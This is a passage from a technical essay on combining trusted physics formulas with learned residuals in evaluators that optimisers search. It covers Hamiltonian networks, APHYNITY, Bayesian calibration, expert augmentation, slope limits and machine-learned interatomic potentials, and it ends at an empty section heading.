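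Hamiltonian motion is also symplectic, which implies that a cloud of possible states keeps its volume as it moves. Gruver and colleagues penalised a neural ODE for departing from symplectic motion. Even at its best setting, the penalty barely improved long predictions.

Most of the Hamiltonian network's advantage came from a more basic fact, that velocity is the rate of change of position. When dq/dt = v was fixed and the network learned only the acceleration, the neural ODE matched the Hamiltonian network on many systems. Hamiltonian networks also did much better with this second-order structure than without it.

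There were exceptions. The Hamiltonian network kept its lead on chains of pendulums described by joint angles, where the formula for energy is much simpler than the one for acceleration. On a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, the plain neural ODE did slightly better than either alternative.

Assuming energy conservation made predictions worse when the system didn't conserve energy. Hamiltonian networks fitted damped pendulums poorly unless they had an extra term for outside forces. On simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with motors and contacts, they did worse than plain neural ODEs on every system tested. Models with second-order structure did best. Gruver and colleagues measured only prediction error, so their results don't show how often a planner would exploit each model.

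Later tests mostly support Gruver and colleagues' account. *Learning Energy Conserving Dynamics Efficiently with Hamiltonian Gaussian Processes* (2023) found that a Hamiltonian network did significantly worse than a neural ODE on two tasks. That network learned H as one unrestricted function, without splitting it into kinetic and potential energy. In mechanical systems this split supplies the second-order structure, so the account would predict the poor result.

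The best evidence on extrapolation comes from *Improving Hamiltonian Learning Through Local Energy Decomposition* (Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette, 2026), which trained networks on a pendulum with energies up to 4 and tested them at 6 and 8. An ordinary Hamiltonian network had a normalised error of 1.3, about as large as the variation in the true motion. A network that also fixed the form of the kinetic energy had an error below one ten-millionth. A pendulum with more energy rotates faster, so its momentum is larger than any in the training data, although the training data already cover its angles. The ordinary network has to extrapolate how energy depends on momentum, while the other network calculates kinetic energy from a fixed formula, p² divided by twice a learned mass.

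Li and colleagues also tested their model on a chain of eight masses, removing one assumption at a time. The full model, which builds the energy from terms that each involve only neighbouring masses, had an error of 0.0049. Without the split between kinetic and potential energy the error was 0.038, and without the neighbour rule it was 0.055. All these versions were still Hamiltonian, so that property alone was not enough for the best accuracy. However, these tests used familiar energies, so they don't show which assumption matters most for extrapolation. An engineer building an evaluator should repeat them on inputs as extreme as those the optimiser will reach.

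### When a trusted part makes the learning harder

Even with a sensible trusted part, a model can predict less accurately than a black box, as Bradley and colleagues found when they predicted deck deflection on the Tamar Bridge. Their data ran from September to January, so a model trained on the first tenth of the record had to predict in colder weather than its training data covered. The trusted part was a straight line fitted to the first 500 readings of temperature and deflection, and a Gaussian process learned the residual.

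The grey-box model did better when training data covered little of the temperature range. It brought the squared error below 30% of the variance with 10% of the record, while a black-box Gaussian process needed 30% of the record. To bring the error below 10% of the variance, the grey box needed 70% of the record, while the black box still needed only 30%. The black box had the lower error at 40 to 60% coverage, and the two were similar once the data included the coldest weather.

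Neural networks showed no such reversal. The grey-box network reached every error target with less data than the black-box network. The networks also used traffic and wind readings, whereas the Gaussian processes used only temperature, so the learning method may not be the only reason for the difference.

Bradley and colleagues suggest that the line doesn't fully describe the effect of temperature, and that subtracting it removes the easy part of the problem and leaves a more complex one. Suppose the true deflection stays at 20 mm below 5°C, but the trusted line keeps falling by 2 mm per degree of cooling. At 0°C the line gives 10 mm, so the residual has to supply the other 10 mm. Subtracting the line has made the task harder, because below 5°C the grey box has to learn a slope that cancels the line's error, whereas a black box only has to learn a constant.

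Subtracting a line can cause trouble even when the line is nearly right. If the signal is a gentle curve with small daily ripples, the curve accounts for most of the variation, and a Gaussian process fitted to the whole signal may have a long length scale, which is the distance over which outputs stay similar. After the line is subtracted, the ripples make up much more of what is left, and the fitted length scale may be short. With the standard kernel, the correlation between outputs d degrees apart is exp(−d²/2l²), where l is the length scale. Three degrees beyond the data, this is 0.96 if l is 10 degrees but only 0.01 if l is 1 degree. With the short length scale, the learned correction has almost vanished at that distance, which leaves any error in the line almost uncorrected. This could explain the bridge result, and the fitted length scales would be a good place to check.

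The study covers one bridge and one trusted line, and no optimiser searched the models for high scores. The results at low coverage are probably the most relevant to an evaluator, because a strong optimiser tends to leave the range of the data. But if the optimiser will stay within a well-covered range, the engineer should also fit a black box and compare the two models before accepting the trusted part.

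### Matching knowledge to structure

Designers often combine several structures, as in the weather model with its fixed transport equation and free source term. A single unrestricted learned term can then undo the guarantees of all the other structures.

| What the engineer knows | Structure | What the learned part can still override |
|---|---|---|
| A score that is roughly right everywhere, with a known largest error | Trusted output plus a clipped residual | The trusted score, by at most b |
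| A useful calculation in other units, or with an unknown error | Trusted output as an input to a network | Everything |
| An equation in which one quantity is unknown | Learned part, within bounds, feeding the equation | Anything the equation can produce within those bounds |
| A rule that is reliable only in certain conditions | Trusted part that takes over in a stated region | Everything outside the region, and part of the score in the transition |
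| The full form of an equation but not its coefficients | Known equation with fitted parameters | The coefficients, within any bounds |
| A property such as monotonicity, symmetry or conservation | Constraint on shape | Everything the property leaves open |

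## Fitting the learned part without letting it replace the trusted part

Most trusted formulas have at least one parameter that must be fitted to data, and training can then divide the prediction between the formula and the residual in different ways. For example, suppose the true score is 3x, the trusted part is θx, and the residual can be ax for any a. The evaluator computes (θ + a)x, so θ = 3 with a = 0 fits perfectly, and so does θ = 1 with a = 2. More data can't determine θ and a, because every pair that adds up to 3 gives the same predictions.

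The predictions start to differ once the residual is no longer linear. A network with tanh units levels off far from its training data, and clipping has the same effect on any network. Suppose the data cover x from 0 to 1, and the residual keeps its value at x = 1 for all larger x.

| Fit | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 5, a = −2 | 3 | 48 |
| θ = 3, a = 0 | 3 | 30 |
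| θ = 1, a = 2 | 3 | 12 |

All three fits match the training data exactly, but with θ = 5 the evaluator overrates x = 10 by 18, and an optimiser would choose that point. The bound of 2(B + b) doesn't help yet, because B is the largest error of the trusted part, which the engineer doesn't know while training can still change θ. At x = 10, for example, the error of θx is 0 if θ = 3 and 20 if θ = 1 or 5.

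In practice, the split often depends on incidental choices in the training set-up. If gradient descent starts with θ and a at zero and uses the same learning rate for each, it stops with both at 1.5. If the learning rate for a is ten times higher, it stops at θ = 0.27 and a = 2.73.

### Fitting the trusted part first

The simplest remedy is to fit θ without the residual, freeze θ, and then train the residual on the remaining error. In the example, this gives θ = 3 and leaves no error for the residual to fit.

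It goes wrong when the formula lacks something important, because θ shifts to compensate. In *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) fit a frictionless equation to a damped pendulum. The equation's swings never shrink, so no frequency matches the data, and the best-fitting one depends on the recording's length. In their simulations, the fitted parameter was off by 13.2%. For two substances that spread and react, an equation with spreading but no reaction gave coefficients that were off by 67.6% on average. If such values are frozen, the residual has to correct the error, much as the grey-box model of the Tamar Bridge had to correct its temperature line.

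### Choosing the smallest residual that fits

Yin and colleagues' own method, APHYNITY, fits both parts together and looks for the smallest residual that still reproduces the data. If the state X of a system changes at a rate dX/dt, the problem is

minimise ‖F_a‖ subject to dX/dt = F_p(X) + F_a(X) throughout the training data

where F_p is the trusted equation with its open parameters, F_a is the network, and ‖F_a‖ measures the size of the network's output over the training states. The constraint fixes the sum, so F_a has to be the gap between the truth and the trusted equation. Making it small means picking the member of the trusted family that lies nearest the truth.

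Yin and colleagues proved that exactly one best split exists if the trusted family is a Chebyshev set, meaning that every point has exactly one nearest member in the set. With the usual squared distance, any closed convex family qualifies, such as the set of all lines θx. A family with gaps may not qualify. For example, if the trusted part had to be either x or 5x, a truth of 3x would be equally far from both.

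An exact fit is hard to impose on a network, so training minimises ‖F_a‖ + λ × (prediction error). After each round, λ is raised in proportion to the remaining error, so the weight on accuracy grows until the model fits. The results below are average errors in the physical parameters. The "plain sum" uses the same two parts but trains them for accuracy alone.

| Trusted equation | Equation alone | Plain sum | APHYNITY |
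|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction and diffusion, with the reaction missing | 67.6% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Waves, with the damping missing | 10.4% | 0.51% | 0.31% |
| Reaction and diffusion, complete | 0.17% | 25.4% | 0.096% |
| Waves, complete | 1.38% | 0.71% | 0.70% |

(The paper's text gives 6.39% where its table has 8.4%.) When the equation was incomplete, even the plain sum recovered the parameters far better than the equation alone. With the complete reaction–diffusion equation, it recovered them far worse, because the network fitted dynamics that the equation could have fitted by itself. APHYNITY avoided this problem. However, all the data came from simulations with little or no noise, and fitting noisy measurements exactly would train the residual on the noise.

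For a formula that turns an input directly into a score, minimizing the residual gives the same θ as fitting the formula alone by least squares, because both minimize the formula's squared error. The two methods differ for systems that change over time. Fitting the equation alone compares whole simulated trajectories, while APHYNITY's residual corrects the rate of change at each state. In a pendulum's rate of change, friction contributes a term proportional to velocity, and gravity contributes a term that depends on the angle. These terms are nearly uncorrelated over many swings, so leaving out friction barely changes the estimate for gravity.

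The nearest member of the family is still not always the true one. Yin and colleagues give the example of a pendulum whose angle follows e^(−t) cos t, for which the correct coefficient for the pull of gravity is 2. They conclude that the smallest residual recovers this coefficient, which is right if angle and velocity are uncorrelated over the training states. But angle and velocity are strongly correlated along this one heavily damped trajectory, so minimising the squared residual would give −0.67, a pull in the wrong direction. The same effect may account for part of the 4% error that APHYNITY left in the lightly damped pendulum.

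### Penalising departure from the trusted part

*Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2021) extends the idea of penalizing an added term to cover networks that act on the output of an equation. In its pendulum model, an encoder network estimates ω, the natural frequency, from a recording, along with a few numbers that have no fixed meaning. A decoder then recreates the recording by solving the pendulum equation, with one network adding a term inside the equation and another adjusting the solution.

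Their main penalty measures the distance between this full model and a physics-only version. In the physics-only version, zero replaces the added term and the solution passes through unadjusted. Two further penalties train the encoder on recordings simulated from the equation alone, for which the correct ω is known. (Expert augmentation, a related method, simulates systems outside the range of the data.)

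The penalties barely changed the average reconstruction error (0.370 without them, 0.363 with them), but they cut the average error in ω from 1.04 to 0.229. For scale, one of the test pendulums had an ω of about 2.15. The equation alone estimated ω about as well (0.232) but reconstructed the recordings badly (1.55). The penalties therefore preserved the equation's accuracy in estimating ω but didn't improve on it.

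Removing only the distance penalty raised the error in ω to 0.889. In a second task, where a quantity spread and drifted along a line, removing either penalty that used simulated recordings did more harm than removing the distance penalty. An engineer probably can't tell in advance which penalties will matter.

A penalty also makes the residual too small when the trusted part needs correcting. If the trusted part is off by t, and training chooses the residual r to minimise (t − r)² + αr², the best r is t/(1 + α). The residual supplies 91% of the missing correction when α = 0.1, but only half when α = 1. PhIHP, a method for learning control, also uses a residual penalty.

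Designers can also constrain the physical parameters, θ, directly. *Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching* (Singh, Lavda and colleagues, 2026) gives them a prior, a distribution over the values considered plausible before seeing the data. On forecasts three or four times longer than those in training, its squared error for a damped pendulum was 0.0028, against 0.0042 for Takeishi and Kalousis's older grey-box method. Some of that gain probably comes from a better training procedure, because a wholly learned model trained in a similar way had an error of 0.0035 and beat the older method on three of the four systems.

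### Putting a prior on the discrepancy

Statisticians dealt with the same ambiguity two decades earlier. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, set out a framework that has become standard for fitting a simulator to measurements:

measurement = trusted model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

The discrepancy δ serves as the residual and is modelled as a Gaussian process with a mean of zero. According to O'Hagan's lecture slides, *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), including δ accounts for extra uncertainty and guards against overfitting θ. The result is a range of values for θ, each weighted by the plausibility of the discrepancy it would require.

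Whether that range contains the true value depends on the prior for δ. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed this in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014) with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The trusted model is θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true value of θ is 0.65, but friction reduces the actual output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The data cover efforts from 0.2 to 4.

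With no discrepancy term, least squares gives θ = 0.566, which is 13% too low. More data shrinks the error bars around this wrong value. If 31 readings each have noise of 0.01, the standard error is below 0.001, and the true value is about a hundred standard errors from the estimate.

A discrepancy term with a vague prior removes the false confidence in θ but doesn't recover its true value. Over the range of the data, the correction never exceeds 0.10 with the wrong value, θ = 0.566, but reaches 0.43 with the true value, θ = 0.65. Any rule that favours small corrections, including APHYNITY's, therefore favours the wrong value. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only when they added realistic prior knowledge about δ. For example, an engineer might know that friction has no effect at very low effort, so δ starts at zero with a slope of zero. The slope of the data near x = 0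 then gives θ directly.

*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) argues that such conditions on the derivatives of δ are strong and hard to obtain, and proposes fixing only the total discrepancy over some range of inputs. Without noise, assuming that δ averages zero over the whole range gives θ = 0.574. Assuming this only for efforts from 0.2 to 1, where the straight line is most nearly right, gives 0.628. Using the correct average gives exactly 0.65. Knowing where the formula works best can therefore improve the estimate of θ, even if the engineer can't describe how the formula fails.

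The machine example also shows that the true θ does not guarantee good extrapolation. At an effort of 6, the real output is 3.0, but the formula alone predicts 3.4 with the wrong θ and 3.9 with the true one. A zero-mean Gaussian process adds almost no correction far from the data, so the fit with the true θ has the larger error. In the opening example, θ = 3 extrapolated perfectly because the true function was exactly 3x. If the formula omits an effect that grows outside the data, as friction does here, a θ that partly compensates for it can predict better for some distance beyond the data.

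One response is to let δ depend on quantities the simulator computes along the way, as well as on the inputs. *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) describes models of this kind, which can improve extrapolation. It adds that there is no established procedure for choosing these quantities, and that fitting θ and δ jointly can still leave the two confounded.

### Residuals that cannot imitate the trusted part

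The remedies so far allow the residual to copy the trusted part and discourage it from doing so. Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, make copying impossible. Let H be the trusted model's output for some input signal and R the residual's output. They impose two conditions, which must hold for every setting of the parameters:

average of R × H = 0

average of R × ∂H/∂θ = 0

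The condition on H, zeroth-order incompatibility, ensures that if the trusted model is right, the best fit has a residual of zero. The condition on ∂H/∂θ, first-order incompatibility, ensures that adding the residual doesn't change the best θ. An engineer can therefore fit θ once and then fit the residual once, without refitting either.

A version of the opening example satisfies both. For x between −1 and 1, the product of x and x² averages zero, so a residual limited to ax² can't reproduce θx. If the truth is 3x + x², the fit gives θ = 3 and a = 1. If the truth is 3x + x³, it gives θ = 3.6 and a = 0, and the remaining error stays visible. Fitting the trusted part alone would also give θ = 3.6. The restriction guarantees that θ is the same with or without the residual, but not that θ is correct.

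Kuang and Lin tested the method on a simulated pendulum driven by a motor. Their trusted model is linear because it treats the pull of gravity as proportional to the angle, when it is really proportional to the sine of the angle. Only the damping is unknown. If the torque is a wave of one frequency, a linear model responds only at that frequency. They built the residual from polynomials that turn such a wave into waves at three, five, seven and more times that frequency. The product of two waves with different frequencies averages to zero over time, so both conditions hold.

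The damping was fitted with a pure wave, the residual was trained on a random torque, and the sum was validated on another random torque. At a medium amplitude, the residual reduced the error on the validation data from 12.45% to 6.25% of the size of the real signal. Refitting the damping after subtracting the residual changed its value by only 0.047%.

At a large amplitude the pendulum swings over the top, which the linear model can't describe. The hybrid reduced the validation mismatch only from 88.76% to 81.83%, though it reached 76.42% on the training data. Kuang and Lin "view this failure of approximation as a good thing", because a hybrid should not hide a broken physical model to match the data.

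Their evidence has two limits. The proof covers only single-frequency waves of a fixed amplitude, while the random torques used to train and validate the residual mix many frequencies. They also didn't train a flexible residual for comparison, though they say one could have fitted the large swings almost perfectly.

A user who needs accurate scores has good reason to prefer a flexible learned residual. A model with an 82% error doesn't help a controller that must swing a pendulum over the top. If the data cover such swings well and nobody needs to know the damping, the flexible residual is the better choice, and a black box may be too.

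The restriction doesn't prevent exploitation either. In Kuang and Lin's set-up, the linear model predicts that a constant torque of 10 can hold the pendulum still at 2.5 radians. The real pendulum has no resting position for any torque above 4. A planner rewarded for holding that angle would choose that torque and fail. The restriction does provide a warning, but only to a developer who has data at that amplitude. One reasonable compromise is to fit both kinds of residual, use the restricted one to judge whether the physics holds, and use the flexible one to score inputs that the data cover.

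### Learning from several systems

The methods so far fit one system or treat every recording separately. In *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024) use the fact that several recordings often come from the same system. They train their model by meta-learning, in which it learns how to fit a new system from a few examples. The model takes some recordings of one pendulum, infers the hidden variables that describe the missing physics, and must then predict other recordings of the same pendulum.

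They prove that this determines the residual's hidden variables (strictly, certain statistics of them) up to a linear transformation. The theorem requires at least de + 1 distinct systems, where d is the number of hidden variables and e is the number of statistics that describe each one's distribution. A pendulum with unknown damping, driving strength and driving frequency has d = 3, and a normal distribution has e = 2, so at least seven systems are required. In their experiment, the correlation between the inferred and true variables passed 0.85 at seven systems and levelled off from eight.

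The proof also assumes that different hidden values never produce the same data. The opening example breaks this assumption because θ = 1 with a = 2 and θ = 3 with a = 0 give identical data, and even recordings from a thousand such systems would not separate them. The theorem covers the residual's variables and gives no separate guarantee for θ. The developer must also know which recordings belong together. Ye and colleagues had no such labels for a real double pendulum, so for each sample they used the seven just before it.

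| Driven, damped pendulum (squared error) | APHYNITY | Takeishi and Kalousis | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the recording used for the fit | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Predicting the same pendulum from a new start | 2.37 | 1.74 | 0.069 |
| Estimating ω | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.016 |

The second row matters most for an evaluator, which has to score states it did not see during fitting. The comparison somewhat favours meta-learning, because only meta-learning trained on the task in this row, and Ye and colleagues had to add an encoder to APHYNITY to include it in the comparison. Even so, a 25-fold difference between two models that reconstruct equally well shows that reconstruction accuracy is weak evidence about the split between the trusted and learned parts.

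Sharing information between systems also helps the Bayesian approach. In a toy example from *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022), using one discrepancy for all the systems reduced the uncertainty in the physical parameters by 54%. Giving each system its own discrepancy, but linking the discrepancies, reduced the uncertainty by 70% on average.

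### Checks to run on a fitted model

Before adding a residual, an engineer can fit the trusted part alone and plot its errors against the inputs. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when these errors form a smooth or correlated pattern. If the errors look like random noise, there is little left for a residual to fit, and it can only take over effects that θ already explains.

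An engineer can test the training procedure on simulated data. The engineer picks a value of θ, generates data from the trusted formula alone, and trains the full evaluator on them. Training should recover the chosen θ and a residual close to zero. The plain sum in Yin and colleagues' experiments would have failed this test, since it had a 25.4% error when the equation was already complete.

On real data, the size of the residual is a rough measure of how much the formula leaves out. For the damped pendulum, Yin and colleagues found that the residual's squared size was 623 when the trusted part included only conservation of energy, 132 when it was the frictionless equation, and 8.5 when it was the full equation. They measured the residual over the training states, so the engineer should also compute it for the candidates that the optimiser selects. The residual can also be small when θ is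 wrong, as in the machine with friction.

Refitting with a different random seed, starting value or learning rate shows whether the data determine θ. If θ changes, the split between the trusted and learned parts is arbitrary, even if every fit predicts equally well. Refitting on different ranges of the data tests the formula. For the machine with friction, least squares gives θ = 0.626 for efforts between 0.2 and 1 and 0.552 for efforts between 3 and 4. A physical constant shouldn't change with the range of efforts, so the formula must be missing something.

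The engineer can then delete the residual, keep the fitted θ, and compare the result with the trusted part fitted alone. In the opening example, θ = 1 without its residual is wrong by 2x, whereas the formula fitted alone makes no error, so the residual is clearly fitting what the formula could fit alone. Some loss of accuracy is normal when the formula is incomplete. For example, the true efficiency of 0.65 fits the machine's output worse than 0.566 does. A large loss is therefore a reason to check θ, not proof that it is wrong.

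Ye, Vadhavkar and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Learning of Hybrid Latent Dynamics*, argue that a model has not identified a system if it reproduces one recording but fails on another from the same system with a different starting point. An engineer can test for this without knowing the system's true parameters, as long as there are at least two such recordings.

Once θ passes, the engineer should freeze it before working out B, because a bound worked out for one value of θ doesn't carry over to another. If later retraining changes θ, the engineer has to work out B again.

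## Restraining the correction where there are no data

A correctly fitted θ describes only the system the data came from. Many evaluators also have to score new systems, such as a different pendulum or a drone with a heavier load. Designers therefore often use an encoder to estimate θ from a short recording of each system, as Takeishi and Kalousis did. The trusted equation may hold for all these systems, but the encoder was trained on only some of them.

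### When the equation holds and the model still fails

Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, tested two methods from the previous section, APHYNITY and the autoencoder of Takeishi and Kalousis. They trained both on simulated damped pendulums with natural frequencies, ω, between 1.5 and 3.1. The encoder received five seconds of each pendulum's motion, and the model predicted the next fifteen. APHYNITY's squared error was about 0.07 on new pendulums from the same range, but 0.41 on slower ones with ω between 0.5 and 1.5. In a second task, where two substances spread and react, a similar shift raised the error about fifty-fold.

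The pendulum equation is as accurate at ω = 1 as at ω = 2, so the fault had to be in a learned part. Wehenkel and colleagues traced it to the encoder, which estimated the physical parameters far less accurately on the shifted systems. Suppose a pendulum has ω = 1, and an encoder trained on nothing below 1.5 outputs 1.5. The equation then accurately simulates a pendulum with the wrong frequency, and for small swings the prediction is half a cycle off after about six seconds. Bounds on the encoder's output wouldn't exclude 1.5, because it is a plausible frequency.

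### Expert augmentation

Wehenkel and colleagues' remedy, expert augmentation, uses the hybrid model to simulate the recordings that the data lack.

1. Train the encoder and the residual together on the real recordings, using APHYNITY or a similar method.
2. With help from someone who knows the system, choose a range of physical parameters that includes the systems the model will have to predict. For the pendulum, Wehenkel and colleagues chose ω from 0.5 to 3.5.
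3. Take a real recording and use the encoder to estimate what the equation leaves out, such as the damping. Draw a new ω from the wide range, then simulate a pendulum with that ω and that damping, using the equation and the learned residual together. Do this for every recording, and store each simulation with its ω.
4. Freeze the residual and continue training the encoder on the real and simulated recordings. Each simulation comes with its true ω, so the training loss can include the encoder's error in ω.

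The table gives squared errors on the shifted systems, converted from average logarithms.

| System | APHYNITY | With augmentation | Takeishi and Kalousis | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | 0.41 | 0.037 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 2.7 | 0.055 | 2.5 | 0.030 |
| Electrical circuit | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Wehenkel and colleagues report that the largest reduction was about 100-fold, but their averages give about 80-fold. Results for the circuit improved little, probably because its electrical properties are hard to infer from a recording.

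Takeishi and Kalousis's method already trains on simulated recordings, and in this comparison it drew them from the same wide range of ω. It still failed on slow pendulums. Its simulations come from the equation alone and train only one part of the encoder, so the full encoder never trains on slow pendulums with friction.

Expert augmentation assumes that the learned residual, which was trained only on the old parameters, is accurate for the new ones. The procedure does not include a check of this assumption. If the residual gives slow pendulums the wrong friction, the encoder trains on motion that no real pendulum would produce. The assumption is more reasonable when the missing effect is just an added term in the equation, as friction is, and when the training data cover the relevant speeds.

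The chosen range must also include the systems the model will be used on, and the designers of these experiments knew which systems those were. A range much too wide can make the model worse on familiar systems, and an equation with many parameters has too many combinations to sample densely. The damping should also be similar to that in the training data. Augmentation still helped a lot when damping was below 0.3 in training and between 0.3 and 0.6 in testing, but larger shifts eventually made the augmented models fail too.

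Wehenkel and colleagues also used videos of a real double pendulum, which loses energy as it swings. They trained their models on the last 16 seconds of each video and tested them on the faster motion of the first 12. Augmented APHYNITY predicted this motion better than ordinary APHYNITY, the frictionless equation alone or a black-box network. But they set the range for the simulated speeds after looking at the speeds in the test data, which an engineer preparing for unknown conditions couldn't do.

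### A residual on faster flights

A residual can lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs even without an encoder. *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to a standard model of a quadrotor and its flight controller to correct the predicted acceleration. The training flights averaged 1.6 metres per second, and three further, more aggressive flights averaged 2.7 metres per second.

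| Flights | Position error, standard model | Position error, with residual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.101 m | 0.064 m | 37% |
| Test, similar to training | 0.097 m | 0.067 m | 31% |
| Faster and more aggressive | 0.114 m | 0.093 m | 18% |

The hybrid model was more accurate in every row, so the residual still helped on the faster flights. But its percentage gain was only half as large at speeds 70% higher, and three flights can't show what happens at even higher speeds.

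Guo and colleagues also used the model as an evaluator, in a planner that searches for a route on which the learned correction stays small. The flight controller does not account for the correction, so it should follow such a route more accurately. When the real quadrotor flew a course of seven waypoints, its average position error was 0.113 m on a conventional smooth route and 0.098 m on the planner's route. This is useful evidence because the optimiser chose the route and a real quadrotor flew it. However, the peak jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was roughly twice as high on the planner's route.

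### Limiting the correction away from the data

Engineers can limit either the size of a residual correction or how fast it changes between points. Suppose the data support a correction of 1 at one point, and the optimiser considers a candidate five units away, where there are no data. The range of possible corrections at that candidate depends on which limit applies.

| Restraint | Correction five units from the data |
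|---|---|
| None | Any value |
| Clipping at b = 2 | Between −2 and 2 |
| Fading to zero within five units | 0 |
| Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 | Almost 0 |
| Slope of at most 1 | Between −4 and 6 |

Clipping is the simplest method, and it gives the bound of 2(B + b). It doesn't require the engineer to know where the data are, but the same value of b applies everywhere. If b is large enough for the biggest correction that the data support, the residual can be equally large where there are no data. A hard clip also has a slope of zero beyond the limit, so an example that pushes the network's output past b stops contributing to its training.

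Fading multiplies the residual by a weight s(x), which is 1 near the data and falls to 0 far from them:

f(x) = g(x) + s(x)r(x)

Far from the data, only the trusted part's error remains. In the earlier example with B = b = 1 and an error of 0.1 near the data, a search that also reached outside the data could lose up to 2.1. If the residual has faded completely at every outside candidate, that limit falls to 1.1. In the transition zone, the limit is between these values.

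Fading requires a measure of distance that reflects real similarity, which is hard to find when inputs have many dimensions. It also discards corrections that are still useful. On Guo and colleagues' faster flights, fading the residual to zero would have lost the remaining 18% improvement. The fading weight also adds its own slope to the score. If a correction of 5 fades to zero over half a unit, the score changes by an average of 10 per unit for no physical reason, and an optimiser can follow that slope.

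Making the learned correction fade to zero away from the data can even encourage the optimiser to exploit the evaluator's errors. Guo and colleagues' planner favours routes with small corrections, so with such fading it would rate the least familiar routes as the easiest to follow. An engineer should therefore check that the optimiser's objective does not reward small corrections before making them fade to zero.

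If a Gaussian process has a preset average of zero, its correction fades automatically far from the data, and it also provides an estimate of its own uncertainty. But the correction can grow before it shrinks. For example, if the measured correction is 0 at x = 0 and 0.1 at x = 0.1, with no noise and a length scale of 1, the process continues the upward trend. Its correction reaches 0.64 near x = 1, more than six times the largest measured value, then falls to 0.04 at x = 3. A Gaussian process may therefore need a clip as well. Guo and colleagues note that it also requires more computation as the amount of data grows. With the standard method, doubling the number of training points takes about eight times as much computation.

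A limit on slope controls how fast the correction can change. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, used one for a drone that has to land precisely. Near the ground, the airflow from the rotors creates forces that the standard equations omit, so Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict them. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's largest singular value is the most that it can stretch the difference between two inputs. A technique called spectral normalisation rescales the matrices during training so that these values multiply to no more than a chosen number, γ. The functions between the layers (ReLUs) don't stretch differences, so for any two inputs

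|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ γ|x − x′|

Limiting the residual's slope prevents sudden jumps, but the error can still grow with distance from the training data. If the residual is off by 0.1 at the nearest training point, and both the residual and the true correction have slopes of up to 1, the error five units away can reach 10.1.

Shi and colleagues prove that the drone's position error shrinks exponentially to a limit proportional to the largest error in the predicted force. The theorem assumes this largest error is finite but does not calculate it. *Neural-Swarm2* (2020), which applies the method to groups of drones, relies on spectral normalisation, which limits the network's slope, to justify the same assumption. But limiting the slope bounds the error only if the true force is also well behaved and the inputs stay within a limited range.

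The slope limit also helps the controller choose motor speeds. The controller needs the predicted force to set the speeds, but the force depends on the speeds. The controller therefore starts from the previous speeds and updates them repeatedly. If the network's slope is small enough, the updates converge to a single set of speeds consistent with the predicted force.

In landing tests, the learned correction reduced the height error from 0.13 m to zero. In flights across a table, where the distance to the surface below changes abruptly, the height error fell from 0.153 m to 0.027 m. The baseline controller had no learned correction, so these figures don't show how much the slope limit contributed.

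A network with a slope limit of γ can't learn a real effect steeper than γ. If the true force changes by 5 over one unit of distance, a network with γ = 2 can reproduce a change of at most 2. Where the real effect is very steep, the trusted part has to supply the steepness, as it does in models of colliding atoms.

### False minima in simulations of atoms

A learned energy function, which chemists call a potential, is always under some optimisation pressure, because simulated atoms accelerate towards lower energy. If the function has a false minimum, like the holes Yuan and Head-Gordon described, atoms can fall into it and stay there.

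Byggmästar, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Nine-element machine-learned interatomic potentials for multiphase refractory alloys*, found evidence that simulations move towards such errors in the potential that runs them. They trained two potentials of different designs and ran half of their simulations with each. They then used quantum mechanics to calculate the correct energies of the structures on which the two disagreed most. The potential that had run the simulation typically gave too low an energy, while the other was about right or too high. Because the simulations were split equally, this can't be explained by one potential underestimating energies in general.

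Adding training data can be a slow way to correct a model's errors. Yan, Fan and Zhu (2025), in *Improving robustness and training efficiency of machine-learned potentials*, studied a ceramic battery material in which lithium ions move through a framework of lanthanum, zirconium and oxygen. They trained a potential on 100 structures, ran simulations with it, added some of the resulting structures to the training set and trained again. After 13 rounds they had 802 structures, and the typical training error was only 0.22 thousandths of an electronvolt (eV) per atom. Yet in simulations above 900 K, some lithium ions collapsed to within 0.13 or 0.65 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of each other. The collapse also distorted other results, such as the temperature at which the material changed its crystal structure on cooling, which was about 740 K, compared with 880 K in a more reliable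 model.

Yan and colleagues then calculated the energy of two lithium atoms on their own. The energy should keep rising as the atoms approach, but it fell once they were closer than a certain "breakdown distance". Thirteen rounds of added data reduced this distance only from 1.51 to 1.32 Å, and raised the energy barrier the atoms must cross to reach it from 1.31 to 2.05 eV. The new structures came from simulations, which seldom produce close pairs, so each round added little information about atoms at short distances.

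The higher barrier makes a collapse rarer. At 1,200 K, the Boltzmann factor, which indicates how often heat supplies a given energy, is about 3 in a million for 1.31 eV and 2.5 in a billion for 2.05 eV. But a one-nanosecond simulation takes a million steps, and Yan and colleagues' model contained 3,584 lithium ions, so there are about 3.6 billion combinations of ion and step. These aren't independent trials, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests why a barrier that looks high may not prevent a collapse in a long simulation. A longer simulation has more chances to reach a configuration where the potential is wrong, much as drawing more answers in best-of-N sampling gives more chances to find one that the evaluator misjudges.

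### What a fixed repulsion changes

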